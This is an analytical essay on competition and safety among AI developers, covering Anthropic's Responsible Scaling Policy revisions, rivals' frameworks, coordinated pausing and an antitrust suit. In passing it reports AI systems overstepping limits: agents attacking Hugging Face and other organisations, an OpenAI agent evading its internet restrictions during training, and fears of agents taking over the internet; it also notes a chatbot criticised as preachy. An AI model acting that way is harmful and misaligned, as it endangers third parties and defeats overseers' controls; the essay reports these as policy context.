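The 2019 paper's conclusion allows that companies might sometimes have to "assume some risk in the expectation that others will reciprocate", which comes close to recommending that somebody go first. But in the paper's account, the company that goes first depends on its rivals to make the risk worthwhile, whereas in Anthropic's account, outsiders reward that company while it waits for its rivals to follow.

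The paper gives a reason to doubt that outsiders will pay for safety. Buyers usually can't tell how safe an AI system is, which is the first weakness it identifies in the market's usual incentives. A company can reduce this problem by publishing its tests or letting in evaluators, so openness matters at least as much to a race to the top as to an agreement. It may matter more, because customers and journalists can't judge some things that rivals' engineers can.

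The two arguments conflict over how close in capability the companies should be. Askell and colleagues thought that close frontrunners would make the problem worse, because each gains more by defecting and knows the other does too. Anthropic's strategy requires it to be a close frontrunner. A careful company that is two years behind attracts few customers and can't show that a safe model can also be a good one. Amodei told Roose that if Anthropic never released anything, the models people used wouldn't be the safe ones.

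*Racing to the Precipice* shows how a closer rival can make disaster more likely. In the earlier example from its model, a lead of 0.2 and a rival's enmity of 0.5 limited the leader's safety level to 0.4. If a newcomer with the same enmity enters only 0.1 behind, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

But a newcomer with an enmity of 0.2 would do no harm, because it wouldn't overtake unless the leader went above 0.5, and the old rival already holds the leader to 0.4. So an extra competitor makes this race worse only if it minds losing, or if the leader thinks it does. Anthropic's founders don't seem to have low enmity towards OpenAI. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they left because they didn't feel its leadership was taking safety seriously.

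In its Charter, OpenAI promised to drop out of the race if a careful rival was about to win. Anthropic proposed to stay in the race and influence the other developers. The two plans could work together only if each company considered the other careful, and neither has said that it does.

### Shared people, uncertain influence

Anthropic's founders almost certainly encountered the ideas in the 2019 paper. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI when it came out, and the paper cites his work on accidents in AI systems. Clark commented on a draft, and Askell later worked with him again at Anthropic.

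None of this establishes that the paper led to the phrase. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example for this kind of problem, and Amodei could have learned it elsewhere. He didn't mention the paper in his Senate testimony or his summit remarks, and Anthropic didn't mention it in *Core views*. That isn't strong evidence against a connection, since chief executives rarely cite papers to senators.

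Clark has changed his emphasis more clearly than his position. In 2019 he signed a post that called industry cooperation instrumental to making AI safe. Five years later he told Perrigo, "So whenever I see competition, I'm like: Cool. Bring it on." The two are compatible, because the 2019 argument was that rivals should cooperate on safety and go on competing over everything else. But Clark had come to see competition as part of the solution, after describing it mainly as the problem in 2019.

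Askell's best-known later work is Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its models. She is its main author, but colleagues wrote parts of it and it is a statement of the company's position, so its remarks on competition can't be read as hers alone. In it, Anthropic concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and describes its own participation as a bet. This is close to the 2019 diagnosis, and it implies that a race to the top is a second-best answer for a world that hasn't managed to coordinate. Amodei seemed to accept this in September 2026, when he called for the industry to slow down together.

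### The charge that Anthropic sped up the race

Critics of the strategy often begin with the work Anthropic's founders did before starting the company. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic has called "arguably the first modern 'large' language model". The company estimates that most of the improvement over GPT-2 came from using about 250 times as much computation. Anyone with enough money could conclude that spending more on computation would produce better models.

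Anthropic has partly defended this work, explaining in a footnote that the team also wanted models that could read and write because these would make it easier to study how an AI engages with human values. Amodei's remark to Perrigo that the technology is "built from simple components" suggests another defence, that somebody else would soon have found the same method. That is plausible, but nobody can say whether it would have taken six months or three years.

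Critics fault Anthropic itself for adding a strong competitor. In Gan's scenario, a third racing lab raised the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent, although all the labs in his model are equally careful. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who truly believes language models could threaten humanity's existence should stop building more advanced ones. Roose also reported that, according to a leaked fund-raising document, Anthropic was seeking as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

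Anthropic's main reply is that safety research needs the most capable models. Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods don't work on small models. It added that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers who study a model's inner workings or retrain it need it in house. According to Roose, the founders had considered working on other companies' models before deciding to raise hundreds of millions of dollars to build their own.

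Amodei gave the senators two further reasons. AI could bring enormous benefits, and if the United States gave up the technology, its adversaries would have it instead. He told Roose that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found this less convincing than the rest, writing that it assumed Anthropic's motives would stay pure even when safety began to hurt its competitive position.

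I think the research argument is the best of these, though it justifies only part of what Anthropic has done. It explains why a safety company would train large models, but not why it should sell them or try to be ahead. To justify those, Anthropic needs the race to the top to work.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back for safety research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told him it was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

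This is *b* in the payoff matrix, the result for a company that is careful when its rival isn't. It was also a poor test of whether examples spread, because rivals couldn't copy restraint they hadn't heard about. Anthropic explained the decision in *Core views* in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. The delay was more useful afterwards as the kind of costly signal that Kydd described. Perrigo wrote that many people concerned with AI safety took it as evidence that Anthropic would put safety before money.

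Anthropic has since moved closer to the front. In 2023 it said it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable publicly available model. In 2026 Dubach described the company as "one of the most aggressive frontier scalers". Anthropic can still be careful in this position, but it can no longer argue that it is only following.

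### Safety as a selling point

If safety sells, companies have a reason to look safe, and looking safe can cost less than being safe. In 2023, sceptics told Roose that AI companies might be exaggerating the dangers of their products to make the products sound powerful. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* made a similar complaint in 2026, that the companies warn of catastrophe while speeding up deployment. In the matrix, a careless company that can imitate a careful one without giving anything up keeps its 8 points. The chemical industry had the same problem, because membership of Responsible Care made good and bad firms look alike.

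Amodei's account of the RSP contains an answer to this. He said that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, and that another founder had spent half of theirs. More importantly, missing a deadline under the policy would affect Anthropic's ability to train and ship models, so several teams had to hire much faster to be ready. Such a policy requires more from a company than a press release does, but outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word for most of this.

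Customers may also care mainly about safety that protects themselves. They will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent facts or leak their data, because those failures hurt them. They gain almost nothing from a safeguard that stops somebody else from making a biological weapon, and they may find it annoying. Roose, who tested Claude in 2023, thought it had slightly stronger guardrails than its competitors, and his biggest frustration was that it could be "dull and preachy". Clark's bet that safer technology makes more money is therefore most likely to be right about harms to customers. It mostly doesn't apply to harm to third parties, which Askell and colleagues gave as a reason why markets fail.

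Amodei points to Anthropic's legal structure as a protection for third parties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against investors' returns, and a trust whose members own no shares can appoint some of the directors. Amodei told Perrigo that Anthropic mostly runs like a normal business, but can do the right thing when its decisions affect people who had no part in the transaction. Perrigo noted that this still leaves power with a small, unaccountable group, and that it was unclear whether the public could sue the directors for neglecting safety.

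Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told Perrigo that voluntary commitments like Anthropic's could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He was glad that companies published them but thought governments should set the thresholds. Amodei has never really disputed this. He called the RSP a prototype for regulation, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he wrote that government action would be needed too. He wanted that action to be as simple as possible and no more burdensome than necessary, partly because some of the companies it coerced might turn out to be right about the risks.

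## Whether rival developers matched each other's safety policies

Amodei wanted rivals to copy the Responsible Scaling Policy and governments to make the best versions compulsory. Companies publish dated, numbered versions of their safety policies, so outsiders can see when a company promised more or less than before. It is harder to tell whether a rival's behaviour prompted the change.

### How the policies spread

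Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of if-then commitments, on 19 September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

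OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Under it, the company would grade models from low to critical in four areas of danger and not release any that still scored high after safeguards. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which also tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities, though the company called it exploratory. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

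In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) took some credit for this, claiming that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. Government pressure could also explain the timing. Before its November 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and its list of good practices included capability thresholds like Anthropic's. Five weeks after the RSP came out, and six days before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on a policy. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in early February 2025, shortly before the Seoul deadline.

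The companies were also getting the same advice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) credits the general idea to METR and mentions government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Anthropic's working example probably made it easier for OpenAI to publish a policy quickly. The Seoul promise is a simpler explanation for why most of the later companies published theirs.

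The companies' actions are better evidence than their written policies. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to build classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block help with biological or chemical weapons. It switched on the full ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI activated comparable protections that July, when it decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. No law required such classifiers, so this looks more like a race to the top than the spread of frameworks does. But both companies' models were approaching the same danger at about the same time, and OpenAI's own framework already called for safeguards at that point.

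### Permission to do less

The companies also converged on clauses that let them lower their safeguards if rivals were less careful.

| Date | Policy | What the company could do about less careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
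| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | Make its adoption of the framework depend on whether others adopted similar protections |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Start from lower safeguards and add the strongest ones only if rivals have them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

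OpenAI's clause drew the most attention at the time. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's clause of October 2024 came first and had fewer conditions. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act, but it didn't promise to stay more protective than the rival.

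These clauses resemble Tit for Tat and could discourage carelessness in the same way, because a company that drops its safeguards can't expect to keep the advantage for long if its rivals are free to do the same. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had such a clause by the spring of 2025, so one careless release by a fourth company could have led all three to weaken their safety commitments.

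Safety testing also seems to have become shorter. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Outsiders could not tell how much of the reduction came from efficiency rather than release pressure, and Askell and colleagues thought this kind of doubt would erode trust between rivals.

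In July 2025, an independent panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, graded seven developers for its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The order fits Anthropic's view of itself as the company setting the example, but the low grades suggest that rivals could match that example without being very safe. The grades depend heavily on what each company discloses, so a secretive company may score lower than its conduct deserves.

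In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted to four lapses in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. In version 2.0, Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the old one had forced teams to rush.

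Version 2.2 made another such adjustment in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It excluded employees with extensive access to Anthropic's systems from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers mostly didn't depend on theft. Both changes are defensible, but they brought the standard closer to what the company could already do. Version 2.1, by contrast, had tightened the policy by adding a new threshold for weapons development.

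### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could provide neither that nor an equally good stopgap, the company would stop training models of similar or greater ability. In the worst case, it would withdraw the model and delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

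Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now only recommendations for the industry. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a lightly revised edition from April.

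Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress.

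| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
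| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The rule in the last row formalizes the race to the top but limits how much Anthropic will spend to keep up. Anthropic also stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, while under the new one it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They also stress that Anthropic kept every protection it already had, including ASL-3, and gave up only promises about future models.

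In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". The reports assess the dangers of its models, including some it uses only internally.

### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had been much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade other companies or governments that the danger was real. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone build a weapon. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the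 research institute RAND, which had found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition explains only part of this. Even a company with no rivals couldn't meet RAND's highest standard today, but it could wait until it was able to. A company with rivals risks falling behind if it waits, so the competitive argument is hard to separate from the practical one.

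Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended the change in most detail. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't neutral. He thought the old policy worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. For example, he doubts that busy teams across the company would have cooperated on classifiers without the demand for ASL-3. But he saw no way to achieve security against hostile states in the couple of years before it might be needed, short of a pause that could last for years. He thought this distorted the company's judgement, because admitting that a model had crossed the threshold would have had drastic consequences.

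Karnofsky also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably fail as a warning. Some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity, and politicians might think Anthropic deluded. For this reason he didn't think the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also take advantage of a careful rival, so the companies' response wouldn't rule one out. He would be right if those companies preferred a race even to a pause by everyone, in which case building trust between them would be pointless.

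He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before it appeared, so no single release by a competitor is likely to have prompted it.

### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz objected mainly to how Anthropic had treated its promise. Anthropic employees had told people outside the company that the RSP bound it, and he thought some of those people had chosen jobs or given their support on that basis. If Anthropic had meant to hold back only while others did, he thought it should have said so prominently. Version 2.2 put the escape clause in a footnote. Mowshowitz didn't want Anthropic to pause merely because it had promised to, and he preferred an open retreat to a quiet one. He still expected the retreat to make later agreements between companies harder, because fewer people would believe them.

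Karnofsky conceded that the original policy had given too strong an impression of a commitment to pause alone. He said he had seen few specific examples of people who had relied on it.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for the competition. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that they had spent years stalling broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. He found Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. Anthropic has supported some regulation, which weakens this criticism, but Williams and Freund make a milder version of it. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign more energetically for stronger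 rules than it has.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more positive one. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought preferable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the change did less harm than it seemed to. They worried more that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

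They also complained that Anthropic would still be assessing itself, which has partly changed. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The Roadmap remains a self-assessment. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that in October it finished building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. It set its own target, which was to match hundreds of outside hackers, and compared the two sets of findings itself. This gives some support to Karnofsky's belief in achievable goals, though a company can also finish early because it chose an easy goal.

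### The threshold arrives

The argument about version 3.0 became a practical one within nine months. In version 3.1 Anthropic had defined its threshold for automated research as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, observed or expected, that was plausibly due to AI doing the research. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had.

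Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Anthropic would have had to reach that level of security before training or deploying such a model. Otherwise, it would have had to pause or use its escape clause. The clause might well have applied, because OpenAI was pursuing automated research too. But Anthropic would have had to invoke it openly, acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and lobby for regulation.

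Version 3.1 requires much less. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close or strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, and it is unlikely to have either. If it had four close competitors and an independent 50 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, its chance of obtaining it about all four would be about 6 per cent. Anthropic conceded that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in.

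Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. No clause seems to have required the delay, which counts against the fear that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise. But the delay was much shorter than the pause, possibly lasting years, that Karnofsky thought the old policy could have required, and Mowshowitz had said that only a long and costly pause would prove him wrong.

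The outside scrutiny meant to make up for the lost promise has been useful but incomplete. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company reviewing its own models might not have published that doubt. However, METR's wider study of the acceleration was harder to check because Anthropic had "redacted a lot", as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details could have shown competitors how to go faster, but a rival would have wanted some of the same details to judge whether Anthropic was being careful.

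### Unreciprocated cooperation

Askell and colleagues warned that a company would stop cooperating if it expected to suffer for doing so alone. Anthropic gave almost exactly this reason for changing its policy. Its expectations about its rivals were enough to prompt the change before the harm had happened, which supports Askell and colleagues' decision to loosen Elster's definition of a collective action problem. In the payoff matrix, Anthropic was claiming that *b*, the result for a careful company with a careless rival, had become intolerably low, and that *p*, its confidence in its rivals, was also low.

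The case also shows the rough limits of setting an example. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it said it could maintain even if rivals didn't, and OpenAI adopted similar ones. But Anthropic abandoned the promises that might have made it fall behind competitors. This fits the matrix with an audience, where a good reputation can make up for a safeguard that lowers a developer's payoff by 2 points but not one that lowers it by 10. It doesn't prove that competition was the cause, since Anthropic might have dropped the promises because it found them impractical.

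The new starting position could make cooperation harder to begin. If Alder and Birch both start out careful and then copy each other, they stay careful and each earns 6 points a round. If each waits for proof that the other is careful, neither starts and each earns 2 points a round, even though either would have followed the other's first move. Anthropic avoids this problem up to ASL-3 because its safeguards there are unconditional. Above that level, two companies with Anthropic's 2026 policy could both be willing to do more, yet each could still be waiting for the other.

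## Agreements to slow down and the limits of competition law

For safeguards beyond ASL-3, Anthropic's 2026 policy can leave two careful companies each waiting for the other to go first. The companies could end the wait by agreeing on a pace, but Askell and colleagues did not propose such an agreement in 2019. They wanted AI companies to cooperate on safety and compete on everything else, and wrote that any joint work would have to comply with antitrust law, the American term for competition law. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies talked publicly about slowing down together. Within a week, four consumers had sued the companies over it.

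### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, which courts have long read as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors whatever the justification, such as those to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any improvement in products or costs. A company found liable in a private suit pays three times the damage.

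Competition law usually allows joint safety testing because each company still decides for itself what to build, what to charge and when to release. If two developers, Alder and Birch, write a common test for models that could help hackers, their customers get safer products without a longer wait. If they instead agree that neither will release a new model before March, their customers have to wait, and neither company has to worry that the other will use the time to take its market. A careful company wants that assurance because it could lose customers by being careful alone, but antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from giving it to each other.

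A good motive may not make an agreement to slow down legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. One antitrust specialist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this case might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

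Competition law allows a company to delay a model on its own, and a rival may then independently decide to do the same. Anthropic's "race to the top" therefore has a legal advantage over an agreement, because a company can set an example without anyone's consent.

The hard cases are agreements that set a shared safety test but also delay releases. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, agree to test every model for at least eight weeks before release. That is a safety standard, but it also stops either of them from releasing a model sooner. A legal analysis on Mondaq puts agreements on release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation close to the limit of what competition law allows, and sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities well within it. This is a problem for the 2019 proposal because, in Gan's model, labs that do more safety work without agreeing on speed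 respond by racing faster, so the agreements that are easiest to defend in court achieve the least.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several rival companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that the world might need to buy time, but that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out.

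The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Jack Clark also signed, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. He had signed OpenAI's blog post about the same problem seven years earlier. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

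Askell and colleagues had little evidence that people in AI companies would prefer a safer race, and the letter provides some. That evidence is weak, because the signatories gave up nothing by signing and at least two of their employers approved. The letter also contained no promises that anyone could break. The tools the signatories asked for would mainly support High Trust. If companies could check each other's speed, a company that secretly sped up would gain less of a lead before its rivals noticed.

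Agreement in principle already existed. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from GovAI, proposed a way for developers to pause together after worrying test results. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought AGI labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Separate pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had already stopped some training by then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company said it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had attacked three organisations, paused its riskier training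 environments for several weeks that summer. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions during training.

Each company had its own reasons to stop, since another attack could bring lawsuits and fines when test environments leak. These pauses therefore don't show that either company would slow down for the industry's sake. No rival promised to wait, and one that carried on gained perhaps two weeks on OpenAI in August, more than a quarter of the time a leading model typically stays in first place. Outsiders also had to rely on both companies' own accounts of what they had stopped.

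Two companies that pause in the same summer for their own reasons look to outsiders much like two companies that agreed to pause, and this similarity soon mattered in court.

### Amodei's first essay and his rivals' replies

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the leading developers to work together. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter did not protect companies from federal antitrust claims.

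Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

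Amodei distinguished pacing AI development from halting it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would verify this. He proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should also set standards together voluntarily, because passing laws takes time.

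Anthropic moved first on openness but did not slow down first. This order was sensible because a company can't reward a rival's restraint unless it can observe that restraint, and evaluators would make it easier to trust a rival. But a rival that welcomed evaluators and continued at full speed would not have broken any promise.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Musk endorsed it but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

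Musk's version would leave most of the problem in place. A company that keeps researching and withholds its products loses sales but keeps its lead, so a rival that stopped researching would still fall behind. His version also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents responsible were still in testing.

### The consumers' suit

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

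Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers suing the companies have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They rely on what the companies' leaders said in public. Amodei wrote in an essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law, and the next day Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The consumers treat the essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. In their view, the request for a waiver proves that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

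The case against the companies seems weakest on what they agreed to do. Lehane described cooperation on safety, Musk expected research to continue, and none of them announced a common speed limit. Google's later conduct doesn't look like a slowdown either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have trained them earlier, and it had never promised to hold them back. Still, the companies' best defence may be that they haven't slowed down together.

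The suit could discourage the openness that Askell and colleagues recommended. One company asked publicly whether cooperation was lawful, and the consumers used the question as evidence against it. Other companies might reasonably decide to say less, which would weaken High Trust whether or not the consumers win.

### Does safety work need an exemption?

Antitrust officials from the current and previous administrations doubted that AI companies needed special treatment. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the companies could use it to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any AI company that had a concern.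 Mondaq reported that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Kanter also said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Askell and colleagues would agree that a company can be careful alone, but they argued that it may lose its market by doing so, which Kanter's remark doesn't address. Khan's view depends on courts being able to make companies pay for harm, and Askell and colleagues doubted that courts could do this for AI.

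Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC as a possible model. It explained that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signatures of malicious software and ways to defend against it, with little antitrust risk, as distinct from information about prices, output, costs or business plans. AI companies could exchange details of model flaws, misuse and incidents on the same basis. That would cover most of what they have done together so far, including OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, but it would not clearly cover an agreement about how fast to train models or when to release them.

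The Justice Department could also issue a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would not stop consumers or state governments from suing, although a judge might find the department's view persuasive. New guidance would therefore not have prevented the *Buist* suit.

Most of the specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted wanted guidance on competition law but no exemption from it. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred that the government regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

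It's unclear whether a slowdown would hurt customers overall. Gan points out that labs would have more computing power for serving customers if they used less of it for research, but customers would wait longer for better models. His model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show which effect is larger. He thinks the model supports treating agreements on research speed differently from agreements on prices, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

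The officials and the companies are partly addressing different questions. Both accept that companies may share information about threats. An exemption would matter mainly for an agreement on the speed of development, the kind officials least want to permit.

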